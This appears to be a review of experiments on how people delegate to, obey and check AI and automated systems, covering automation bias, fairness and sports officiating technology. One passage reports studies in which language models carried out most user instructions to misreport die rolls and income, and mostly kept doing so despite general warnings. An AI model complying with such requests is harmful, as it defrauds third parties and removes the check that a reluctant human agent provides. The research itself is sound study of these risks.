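This is only weak evidence that fear of bias doesn't matter. A shared taste in paintings is a much weaker motive for favouritism than family or money, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Participants did notice the possibility of bias, since those who knew about the paintings rated the decisions about a third of a point lower on seven-point scales of satisfaction and fairness. Luhan says in a University of Portsmouth press release (2024) that people are open to algorithms especially because of their potential for unbiased decisions, but his experiment did not support that explanation.

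The human decision-maker in this experiment had nothing to gain, a condition missing from Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments. Most participants still preferred the algorithm, so suspicion of self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the algorithm combined hundreds of opinions, while the human was a single stranger. Participants may have preferred the algorithm simply because it drew on more people's opinions. Chugunova and Luhan found that people's appetite for risk did not predict their choice, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A more direct test would offer participants a person who applied the survey results.

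Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* that people considered AI more impartial but still preferred humans to allocate scarce resources.

Chugunova and Luhan's participants had to choose a decision-maker before seeing any decisions. They later rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for both satisfaction and fairness, after adjustment for what they had won or lost. The difference in fairness was not statistically significant in a second analysis that added people who had been given no choice of decision-maker.

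Inconsistency made a much bigger difference. Participants accepted decisions based on principles they didn't share, such as equal shares or reward for effort. But when a decision followed no single principle, they rated it 0.8 points lower for satisfaction and 1.4 lower for fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made it. The algorithm made 13% of its decisions this way and the humans only 3%, so anyone who chose the algorithm for consistency was more likely to be disappointed. The algorithm made a separate random draw for each kind of token, so it could let a player keep her winnings from a coin toss but make her share what she had earned by counting.

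### Telling a machine to cheat

People who delegate a task to an AI can use their instructions to get around a rule. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 Americans watch ten rolls of a die on a screen. Participants earned one cent for every spot reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents and ten sixes would earn 60. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

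| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports, ranging from honest to all sixes | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

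In a second experiment with 801 people, everyone except the group that reported in person could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the percentages were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as liars and that a vague instruction helps them avoid it. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to state that a two should count as a six. If she turns a dial towards profit instead, the program makes the same false report without her having to spell it out. This explanation fits the bottom half of the table better than the top. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules.

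The 15% figure may make goal-setting look worse than it is. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who moved it one notch from that end counted as a partial cheat. However, the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the numbers participants reported instead of sorting people into categories.

Most people now instruct an AI in ordinary language. In another experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a language model and a human agent. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. Some only hinted at it. One participant quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

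Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and an agent then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, participants intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but independent readers of the instructions could not detect it. When giving instructions in words, people seem only slightly more willing, if at all, to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person.

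Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. Most of the models still cheated in the dice game after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company could ban a few obvious frauds this way, but it could not foresee every lie an employee might request.

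At work, a human agent's reluctance to cheat is a safeguard. A manager who wants false safety records normally needs a clerk willing to write them, and most of the human agents in these experiments would not cheat fully on request. A company that replaces the clerk with an obedient model loses this safeguard, perhaps without noticing. It may gain another, since delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, as Köbis and colleagues point out.

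After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in the dice and tax games said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. They may still delegate when it is convenient. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) let people hand decisions in paid games to an AI. Participants delegated at least 20% of decisions in every situation, and more than half of their decisions about whether to trust another player. They had an incentive to delegate, because those who decided for themselves had to write a justification.

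*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group loses out if its members contribute too little. The paper also cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times more when they dealt with a machine than with a person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. A benefits office that replaced its interviewers with a chatbot might therefore treat every claimant alike but get less honest answers.

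### What people expect of a model acting for someone

People also judge those who let a model act for them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in the UK and US how socially appropriate various decisions were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed instead of their own opinion.

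The first experiment used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Participants rated a division as less appropriate when a model made it on somebody's behalf than when the person made it directly, although the most common response was the same in both cases. The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a human's, but they considered a rejection by a model no less appropriate than one by a human.

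People held a model to a different standard when it proposed how to share money, but not when it turned down somebody else's proposal. This resembles the distinction between making and upholding rules in Nyilasy and colleagues' work. It is also useful evidence because the model's user has something to gain in this setting. Still, Niszczota and Antoniou measured people's beliefs about what is appropriate, and participants did not have to accept a costly rejection from a model themselves.

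### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

An employee may use the same chatbot to polish an email and to check a contract against company policy, and it may be much better at one task than the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people form a new estimate of an AI's accuracy when the task changes.

Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants spot grammar errors, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. On each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, with a bonus for good performance. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

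Participants carried over part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If one person's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was typically 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Suppose one participant finishes the picture questions believing the AI is 85% accurate, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is 45% accurate. They would then begin planning trips with estimates 12 to 16 points apart, although they face the same AI with the same accuracy.

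Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would reset her estimate of the AI when the task changes. That is too strict in general, because an AI that does well on one task may well be better than average on others. Some people are also more optimistic about AI in every task, which would produce a similar pattern, though the analysis tried to allow for this. Still, carrying an estimate over is risky when the tasks have little in common, such as polishing prose and applying a policy.

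Participants also learned slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues compared their estimates with *Bayes' rule*, which gives the correct change in a belief after new evidence. The size of the change depends on how firmly somebody holds the belief. To measure this, the researchers asked participants in advance how they would react to a right or wrong answer. If *m* is the current estimate and *n* is the number of past answers that the initial belief is worth, the estimate should fall after a mistake on the first round by

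*m* / (*n* + 1).

Someone who thinks the AI is 70% accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers, should therefore lower her estimate by 7 points to 63%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only by about half as much as they should have, which would leave her at 66.5%.

These estimates affected reliance, because people delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate. Many compliance tasks offer even less chance to correct a mistaken belief. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the right answer within seconds, while an employee who accepts a chatbot's wrong reading of a contract may never discover the mistake. A manager could help by having staff test the chatbot on a few contracts with known answers before they rely on it for the rest.

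### From small tasks to workplaces

Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating on die rolls predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. They also report that behaviour in the tax game corresponds well to real tax compliance. This makes the games useful for comparing conditions, but the percentages may not carry over to other settings. For example, the dice game is not evidence that 85% of accountants would cheat if their software had a profit dial.

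The percentages might be higher or lower at work. Participants were anonymous, so cheating could not damage their reputations, whereas an accountant could lose her job. But they also had little to gain, and someone who would not lie for 25 cents might lie for a $10,000 bonus.

The differences between human and AI conditions are more likely to carry over, provided that whatever the laboratory leaves out affects both conditions alike. Blame, which nobody could face in the coins task, may affect them differently. An employee who follows a bad instruction from her manager can point to the manager. If the instruction came from software, she may feel safe because the company approved it, or exposed because nobody else will accept responsibility.

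Employees also use the same system for months and see how their colleagues treat it, while the coins task lasted 20 seconds. Gächter and colleagues' finding about people who saw others jump the light suggests that employees could become less likely to obey an AI's rule once a few colleagues openly ignore it. Compliance tasks also often require an employee to consider an AI's verdict and decide whether somebody else broke a rule, which none of these participants had to do.

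## Experiments on people who check or use an AI's findings

Organisations often have a person review an AI's findings before acting on them, expecting the reviewer to catch mistakes. Experimenters can test this by planting mistakes in the output and counting how many the reviewer accepts. When other evidence contradicts the AI, people still follow it more than half the time in some experiments, but only about one time in ten in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on how easily they can see the contrary evidence.

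### A cockpit task with an unreliable aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, before modern AI. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

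The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows how many events the average student got right. The "about 6" figure follows from the totals.

| Event | Number | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

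Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map would have shown them the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aid still raised the overall score, because it prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about 6. It would do more harm than good only if the errors it caused were at least 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. If students had reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

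Students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A manager therefore can't assume that an employee who doubts a system will check it.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could check. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, but said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected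 cues that had not been present. Asking staff is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked an output.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain such lapses by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. A student struggling with a joystick has good reason to check the gauges less often if a machine also monitors them. One of Skitka's results fits this explanation poorly, though. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the marker on target better than students without it. They did not do significantly better, so some of them may simply have relaxed.

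### Reports of illegal posts

A student could catch the aid's mistakes by looking at a gauge, but in many compliance tasks the checker also has to interpret a rule. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users must explain why they think it is illegal.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested whether a language model could help people identify which provision of German law an illegal post broke. They showed 450 people in Germany a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to choose a provision for each illegal post and could earn a bonus for getting it right. One group had no help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In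 both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

Of the people who saw a single suggestion, 86.7% chose the correct provision when the AI was right, but only 46% did when it was wrong. Some of the other 54% may have chosen a wrong provision that the AI hadn't suggested, and some would have made a mistake without any help. People were much more likely to go wrong when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as suggesting incitement to crime for a case of hate speech, than when it suggested an irrelevant law. Better models may therefore not make checking easier, because the mistakes that remain are likely to be the plausible ones.

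The AI was wrong about half of the illegal posts, far more often than a company would tolerate. Participants saw only two such posts, so they had little chance to notice. In a real system with fewer errors, people would probably be less alert to them.

### Recruiters, bankers and auditors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist bad advice better than the public, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. The study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compared participants who received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated with those who received them from an AI designed to be fair.

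The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

These professionals were not necessarily careless, because discrimination is hard to see in individual cases. Suppose an AI recommends 60% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews ten men and ten women will typically see it recommend six men and four women. But a fair AI that recommends half of each group would produce a gap at least that large in men's favour about a quarter of the time by chance. The recruiter has too little evidence to object, so accepting the recommendations isn't overreliance as defined earlier. The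 bias would be obvious to someone who examined the recommendations for a thousand men and a thousand women. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of review systemic oversight, and careful review of individual files cannot replace it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals' choices reflected their own preferences, including their prejudices, about as much with an AI as without one.

Other professionals rely on AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimates. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Auditors are supposed to challenge the client, so their distrust of the AI benefited the client.

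People can also recognise bad output when they have information that the machine lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This was an observational study of real cases, not a controlled experiment.

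### Three Dutch experiments that found no automation bias

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) presents the strongest contrary evidence. Participants imagined serving on the board of a Dutch school that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance for each teacher. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

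Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The table shows the percentage who followed the score and dismissed the teacher it ranked lowest.

| Study | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
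| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Citizens were a reasonable group to test, since parents and other volunteers can sit on Dutch school boards.

Even the 11% may overstate how often people deferred to the algorithm. In Study 1, 11.2% of those who saw its scores dismissed the remaining teacher, whom neither source had ranked last. If they were choosing carelessly, some of those who seemed to follow the score may have been too.

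These results conflict with Skitka's less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from human experts, and found that people did not prefer the algorithm's advice. An organisation deciding whether to add software to a job staff already do alone needs Skitka's comparison, while one choosing between software and consultants needs Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's.

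It is also unclear who made a mistake in the Dutch studies. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were infallible, so following a contrary instruction was plainly wrong. The school board had no such certainty. Someone who believed the score was 95% accurate could reasonably have trusted it over one officer's opinion, and the roughly 80% of citizens who dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation may have relied too little on the score.

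The tasks differed in other ways that would make participants in the school board experiment less likely to defer to the algorithm. They saw both sources side by side in one table and had nothing else to do, so the contrary evidence was hard to miss. Skitka's students had to look away from a moving target to find it. The school board participants also made only one decision, so they had no run of correct scores to make them trust the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that most participants had little experience of such algorithms and were sceptical of them, while pilots use reliable automation every day. They expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that usually work.

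The school board task could help separate these explanations. Participants could make decisions about each of 50 groups of teachers in a row, with the score and the evaluation agreeing for the first 45. Some would see the evaluations in the table, and others would have to open a separate file to read them. If inattention is the main problem, those who had to open a file should follow the score much more often once the sources disagree.

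### Advice that matches a stereotype

In Studies 2 and 3, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent followed the score.

| | Algorithm, Dutch name | Algorithm, Moroccan name | Consultants, Dutch name | Consultants, Moroccan name |
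|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

In Study 2, participants followed the score 12.3% of the time for the teacher with a Moroccan name and 8.6% for the one with a Dutch name. The difference is suggestive but fragile, because it amounts to about a dozen people and was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = .042), which checks for a difference in the predicted direction alone.

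Nearly all of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The study was too small to show that stereotypes affect people's use of advice from consultants and algorithms differently (*p* = .147), and it is only weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. Better evidence comes from American research that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed a risk score more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override low scores for Black defendants than similar scores for white defendants.

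In Study 3 the pattern was the opposite, and civil servants spared the teacher with a Moroccan name more often. They answered in February 2021, weeks after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. When asked for an example of an algorithm used by public bodies, a third of them mentioned the scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them alert to both algorithms and discrimination. In support of this, among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

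The civil servants differed from the earlier participants in other ways too. They were older, averaging 55, and nearly three-quarters were men. They may also have had more training in treating people equally. A government-linked panel invited them to take part, so some may have given the answer they thought an employer would want. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart, or say how long any effect of the scandal lasted.

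### What a remedy has to do

An organisation could cut overreliance by telling its staff that the AI is useless, but they would then reject good output along with bad. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right 90% of the time. One checker accepts 90% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones, so she ends up with the right answer in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%

of cases. After a stern warning, she accepts 60% of the right verdicts and 30% of the wrong ones. She now catches many more of the AI's mistakes, but she is right in only 61% of cases. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 percentage points, so she has become more suspicious without getting better at telling right from wrong. A remedy that works widens that gap.

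### Explanations and counterarguments

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Having an AI explain itself may therefore not help people spot bad reasoning. A fluent reason for a wrong answer can be persuasive, especially to someone who lacks the knowledge to check it.

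Arguments on both sides worked better in the experiment on illegal posts. The table shows how often participants chose the correct provision, and how long they typically took when the AI was right.

| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Seeing both sides raised people's accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 points when the AI was right. People had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The 4.7-point drop could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not rule out a real effect.

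If both figures are taken at face value, the better choice depends on how often the AI is right. Arguments on both sides produce more correct answers overall as long as the AI's accuracy is below

28 / (28 + 4.7) ≈ 86%.

Above that, the single suggestion does better, because the rare errors no longer outweigh the small loss on all the other cases. A platform with a very accurate model might still prefer the arguments if wrong reports do more harm than missed ones. It could also use them only when the model is unsure, as Sekwenz and colleagues suggest.

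Better choices did not make reports better in other respects. Participants' written reasons were no better with either kind of AI help than without it. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single suggestion. That difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that weighing arguments makes people more lenient.

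### Deciding before seeing the answer

An experiment described in UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) shows that making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's is not enough to prevent overreliance. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone and saw eight images flash by, each marked as friend or enemy. They then saw one image without its mark and had to decide from memory whether to fire. After they chose, a robot gave a randomly chosen opinion.

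When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers about two-thirds of the time, although the researchers had told them it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Switching at random in two-thirds of those cases would have lowered it only to about 57%, so participants showed no sign of knowing when to keep their own answer. But they had only a fleeting memory to rely on, and a checker with a document in front of her might be better at resisting wrong advice. The experiment also had no group that heard the robot before answering, so it cannot show whether committing to an answer first helped.

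In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first did not take longer. It seems to have made the radiologists more attached to their own answers without making them better at judging the AI's.

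*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested, on 199 people, three designs meant to make users think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Users had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An employer who relied on such a design might therefore mainly help its most careful staff, while other staff found it annoying.

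In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) also object that these measures assume people know when a question is beyond their expertise. A tax adviser who pauses over an AI's answer on employment law may still be unable to see what is wrong with it.

### Warnings, training and accountability

Skitka tested several simpler remedies in a second experiment, in which 144 students did the cockpit task alone or in pairs. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions made no difference. Neither did adding a second person to share responsibility for monitoring the gauges and map, but this co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on and might have helped more without them.

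Training helped only when it was specific. The table shows how many of the six wrong instructions students followed on average.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify instructions | 3.31 |
| Also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

The difference between the first and last groups is large (Cohen's *d* of about 0.75), but each group had only about 32 crews, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.25. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and training did not reduce omission errors. That makes sense if people make omission errors because they aren't looking, since an aid that stays silent gives them nothing to verify. Skitka did not report how often each group followed correct instructions, so the training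 may have made students more suspicious in general.

Evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The finding therefore doesn't show that employers can get pilots to check more by holding them accountable. Professionals may also feel responsible already, in which case a new rule would have less effect.

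### Planted errors

An organisation can at least measure how well its staff catch the AI's errors by slipping known errors into its output, as the experimenters did. If a manager plants 50 errors over a month and a checker catches 40, her true catch rate is probably within about 11 percentage points of 80%. The manager should also count how often she rejects verdicts known to be right, because otherwise a checker who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

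Planted errors may also keep people alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people miss far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contain one than when half do. Rarity made people more willing to answer "nothing there", but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Adding targets should therefore produce more true alarms and more false ones.

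Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked better, because people then kept a sensible threshold when targets became rare again. These people searched images without an AI, so the idea that such practice would also help someone checking an AI's verdicts is an inference. Planted errors also take up checking time, and somebody must remove them before they affect a real customer.

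### The price of checking everything

All these remedies depend on people having time to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to review an AI's marking of 82 student answers against a model solution, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer they expected the AI to mark incorrectly. The study was small and did not measure which approach caught more errors.

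Adding a checker can make decisions worse. Yang and Ma cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. The average shortfall across 106 experiments was 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were mostly in decision tasks, particularly where one partner was much better than the other. If an AI applies a precise rule far more accurately than the staff who check it, they will correct some of its mistakes and add others of their own. The organisation may do better to have staff examine a random sample of verdicts thoroughly than spend 15 seconds on every verdict.

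## Records from sport and public inspection

Records of ordinary work show how officials behave over months and years with their reputations at stake, which is hard to imitate in a laboratory. But it is hard to know which of their decisions were right. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have come back for his trial, and a judge who disagrees with a risk score may know something that the score leaves out.

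Professional sport mostly avoids these problems. The rules about where a ball must land or pass are explicit, and cameras measure where it went. Researchers can therefore compare every human call with a measurement, including those nobody disputed. Tax offices and traffic police seldom have such a benchmark, but some have published what happened to the cases a machine flagged.

### Tennis calls that a machine can overturn

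In tennis, a ball that touches the boundary line is in, and a player who hits the ball out normally loses the point. Officials judge by eye whether the ball was in. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge the officials' calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. A screen in the stadium shows the result, which overrides the official. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when the official was right.

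At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye recorded matches before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could measure officials' errors with and without challenges. They compared 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. Officials moved their decision threshold towards "in" when players could challenge. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25% without challenges. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

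The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is harder to correct. If an official wrongly calls a ball in and the opponent challenges successfully, the opponent normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so once Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire must judge whether the other player could have returned it, then award the point or order a replay. Either decision can start an argument, which an official avoids by calling a doubtful ball in.

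A wish to avoid reversals would not alone explain the shift. Among mistakes within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so an official who cared only about reversals had reason to call more balls out. After a successful challenge, officials also shifted toward the opposite call on the next close balls, and they shifted further if the corrected call was a wrong "out" call.

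Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care when a machine could correct them. On calls within 100 mm of the line, officials' overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower when calls could be challenged. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes a rise of more than about half a percentage point unlikely.

The comparison is limited because nearly all the matches without challenges came earlier and the data do not identify the officials. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments that appear in both groups, their overall measure of the shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. However, a senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. The reactions within matches, which don't depend on comparing different years, also suggest that the challenges caused the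 shift.

A buyer who estimates a review system's value from the staff's old error rates will therefore misjudge it. Almog and colleagues estimate that, if all uncorrected mistakes are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the officials' reaction justified spending about 32% more on review. But if an uncorrected "in" mistake does more than about four times as much harm as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the reaction made the system less valuable than the old error rates would suggest.

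### How baseball wrote a new strike zone

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball toward a batter, who tries to hit it. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the *strike zone*, an invisible box above a plate on the ground. If it did, the pitch is a strike. Otherwise it is a "ball". Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

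Major League Baseball, the top American league, spent seven years working out how to automate the strike zone, even though the rulebook defines it precisely. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) traced the process in *Inside Baseball* through documents, observation and interviews with seven league executives and eleven fans. The zone the machine enforces differs from the one in the rulebook.

| | Rulebook zone | Automated zone |
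|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | A box as deep as the plate | A flat rectangle above the middle of the plate |

MLB abandoned a strike zone based on the batter's stance because its cameras had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, and a 2023 trial raised doubts about the reliability of the data. The zone is now based on standing height, which is easier to measure, but a batter who crouches no longer gets a smaller zone.

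MLB chose the percentages while trying to make games more entertaining by getting batters to hit the ball more often. It tried setting the top of the strike zone at between 51% and 56% of a batter's height. Shrinking the zone reduced strikeouts but produced more walks, which are no more exciting than strikeouts. The league settled on a zone slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

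The flat shape reflects how umpires were already calling pitches. A curveball drops so sharply that it can clip the front of the box and still reach the catcher very low. Under the rulebook that is a strike, but umpires rarely call it one, and players complained when the machine did. One executive said umpires had warned that teams would be in uproar if they called such pitches strikes. MLB therefore replaced the box with a rectangle, and later moved the rectangle from the front of the plate to the middle.

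MLB also had to decide how often to use the machine. In a 2024 league survey of players and coaches, 54% preferred a system of challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone, and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Fans ranked the options in the same order. Challenges appeal partly because they preserve *framing*, a catcher's skill at receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Players and fans admire this skill, although it works by misleading the umpire.

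Fans whom Wang and colleagues interviewed trusted the system as a neutral measurement. One called it "99% accurate", and another said its margin of error was very slim. They based their confidence on the stadium animation that shows the ball against the automated zone after a challenge. The animation can show that the machine applied its zone correctly, but not that the zone matches the rulebook.

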